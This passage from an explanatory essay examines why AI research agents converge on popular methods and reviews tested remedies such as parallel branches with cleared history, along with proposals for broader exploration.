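Mabrok has a point, in that an agent does not need tenure and has not spent ten years mastering one technique. Chen and colleagues' agents had no reputation to defend, and they switched training methods when another scored better.

But developers can bring career incentives back through training. A model trained to predict citations can favor a crowded direction even though it has no career of its own, because the careers of the scientists it learned from depended partly on working in popular areas. Benchmark scores have a similar effect, since many of the people who tuned the leading methods needed publishable results.

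Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had no career at stake, yet it avoided bold ideas after a failure and returned to familiar papers, as an ambitious young researcher might. These habits could have come from its training data, later training or the keep-or-discard rule, and one run isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

Time limits also affect which methods look promising. Each method in Chen and colleagues' study had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. This made hundreds of attempts practical, but a method that needs a week to show its value would look like a failure, just as a slow project can look bad at a scientist's annual review.

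Developers could test Mabrok's claim directly by training three copies of one model with different rewards, one based on citations, one on benchmark scores, and one on comparisons that give each method equal tuning and adequate software. All three would then choose among the same research proposals. If the third copy funded neglected methods more often, and those methods did better after further investment, the reward would explain the models' choices better than their lack of a career would.

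### Changing how agents work

Researchers have run controlled tests of some ways to make agents explore more widely. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) starts with the finding that separate runs of an agent often get stuck in different "idea basins", or groups of similar solutions. Eight runs on one problem ended with scores between 68 and 100, and the gaps remained after a lot of extra computing.

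Their remedy begins with four agents working separately. After each has used about 6% of the total budget, the one with the highest score continues alone. A third and two-thirds of the way through, the system branches into four new agents, each with a copy of the files, and clears the chat history so that they keep the work but not the old reasoning. The best of the four then continues. On 13 tasks with equal budgets, this method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs. In another test on 11 tasks, branching alone scored 0.57, clearing the history alone scored 0.55, and doing both scored 0.71.

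The evidence for other remedies is weaker or conflicting. BestHub's *How 9 Parallel Claude Agents Surpassed Human Researchers in Weak‑to‑Strong Supervision* is the source of the result for different starting directions in weak-to-strong training.

| Change | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel branches with cleared history | Cai and colleagues, 13 tasks | Large gain |
| A different vague direction for each agent | Wen and colleagues, according to BestHub | Large gain over one shared prompt |
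| A different human idea for each agent | Chen and colleagues | No gain |
| Only novel ideas allowed | Chen and colleagues, two behaviours | One audit better, one worse |
| Minimum time for exploration | Kirgis and colleagues, two projects | Agents still settled early |
| More time and money | *ResearchGym*, five tasks | No gain |
| Bold ideas required | Safdar and Saadeldin, one run | New directions tried, but no comparison run |
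| Return to earlier designs, or keep several rivals | Safdar and Saadeldin, proposal only | Untested |

The second and third rows may differ because a vague direction leaves an agent more freedom than a specific idea does. The tasks also differed, so this is only a guess. *AIM* (2026) has agents state whether each choice explores something new or develops a promising idea. The agents explored more in early rounds than in later ones, but this does not show that stating the choice improved the results.

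Running more experiments in parallel helps only if the agents can manage them. Agents in *ResearchGym* did worse when they were allowed to run several experiments at once. One agent saw empty logs, assumed that three jobs had failed and cancelled them all. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem by having a fixed program create and select the branches.

Even their method could reinforce lock-in, because it selects branches by raw score. Suppose one branch puts a unit into A and another puts a unit into B. A scores 2.00 and B scores 1.84, so the system discards B, although B would have won with four units. Choosing the branch that improved most would keep B, which gained 0.54 while A gained 0.27. But that rule also favours poor methods that have had little work. A direction with a merit of 0.9 and one unit of past investment would gain 0.37 from a second unit, also more than A's gain, yet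 four new units would bring it only to 2.01.

Safdar and Saadeldin suggest labelling each finding with the conditions under which it held and repeating the test when those conditions change. An agent could use such labels to retry a rejected method when a faster kernel or a suitable chip appears. Mabrok proposes AI reviewers that question a field's basic assumptions, as well as tools that translate results from one mathematical language into another. No one has tested whether either proposal leads researchers to better methods.

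Safdar and Saadeldin would also require an agent to try a completely new mechanism at regular intervals, even if it seems unlikely to work. The agent will probably discard a new mechanism if it runs only one experiment on it, as their own agent did with linear attention. A method like B needs several guaranteed experiments so that the agent can fix the code and tune the settings before comparing it with the leading method.
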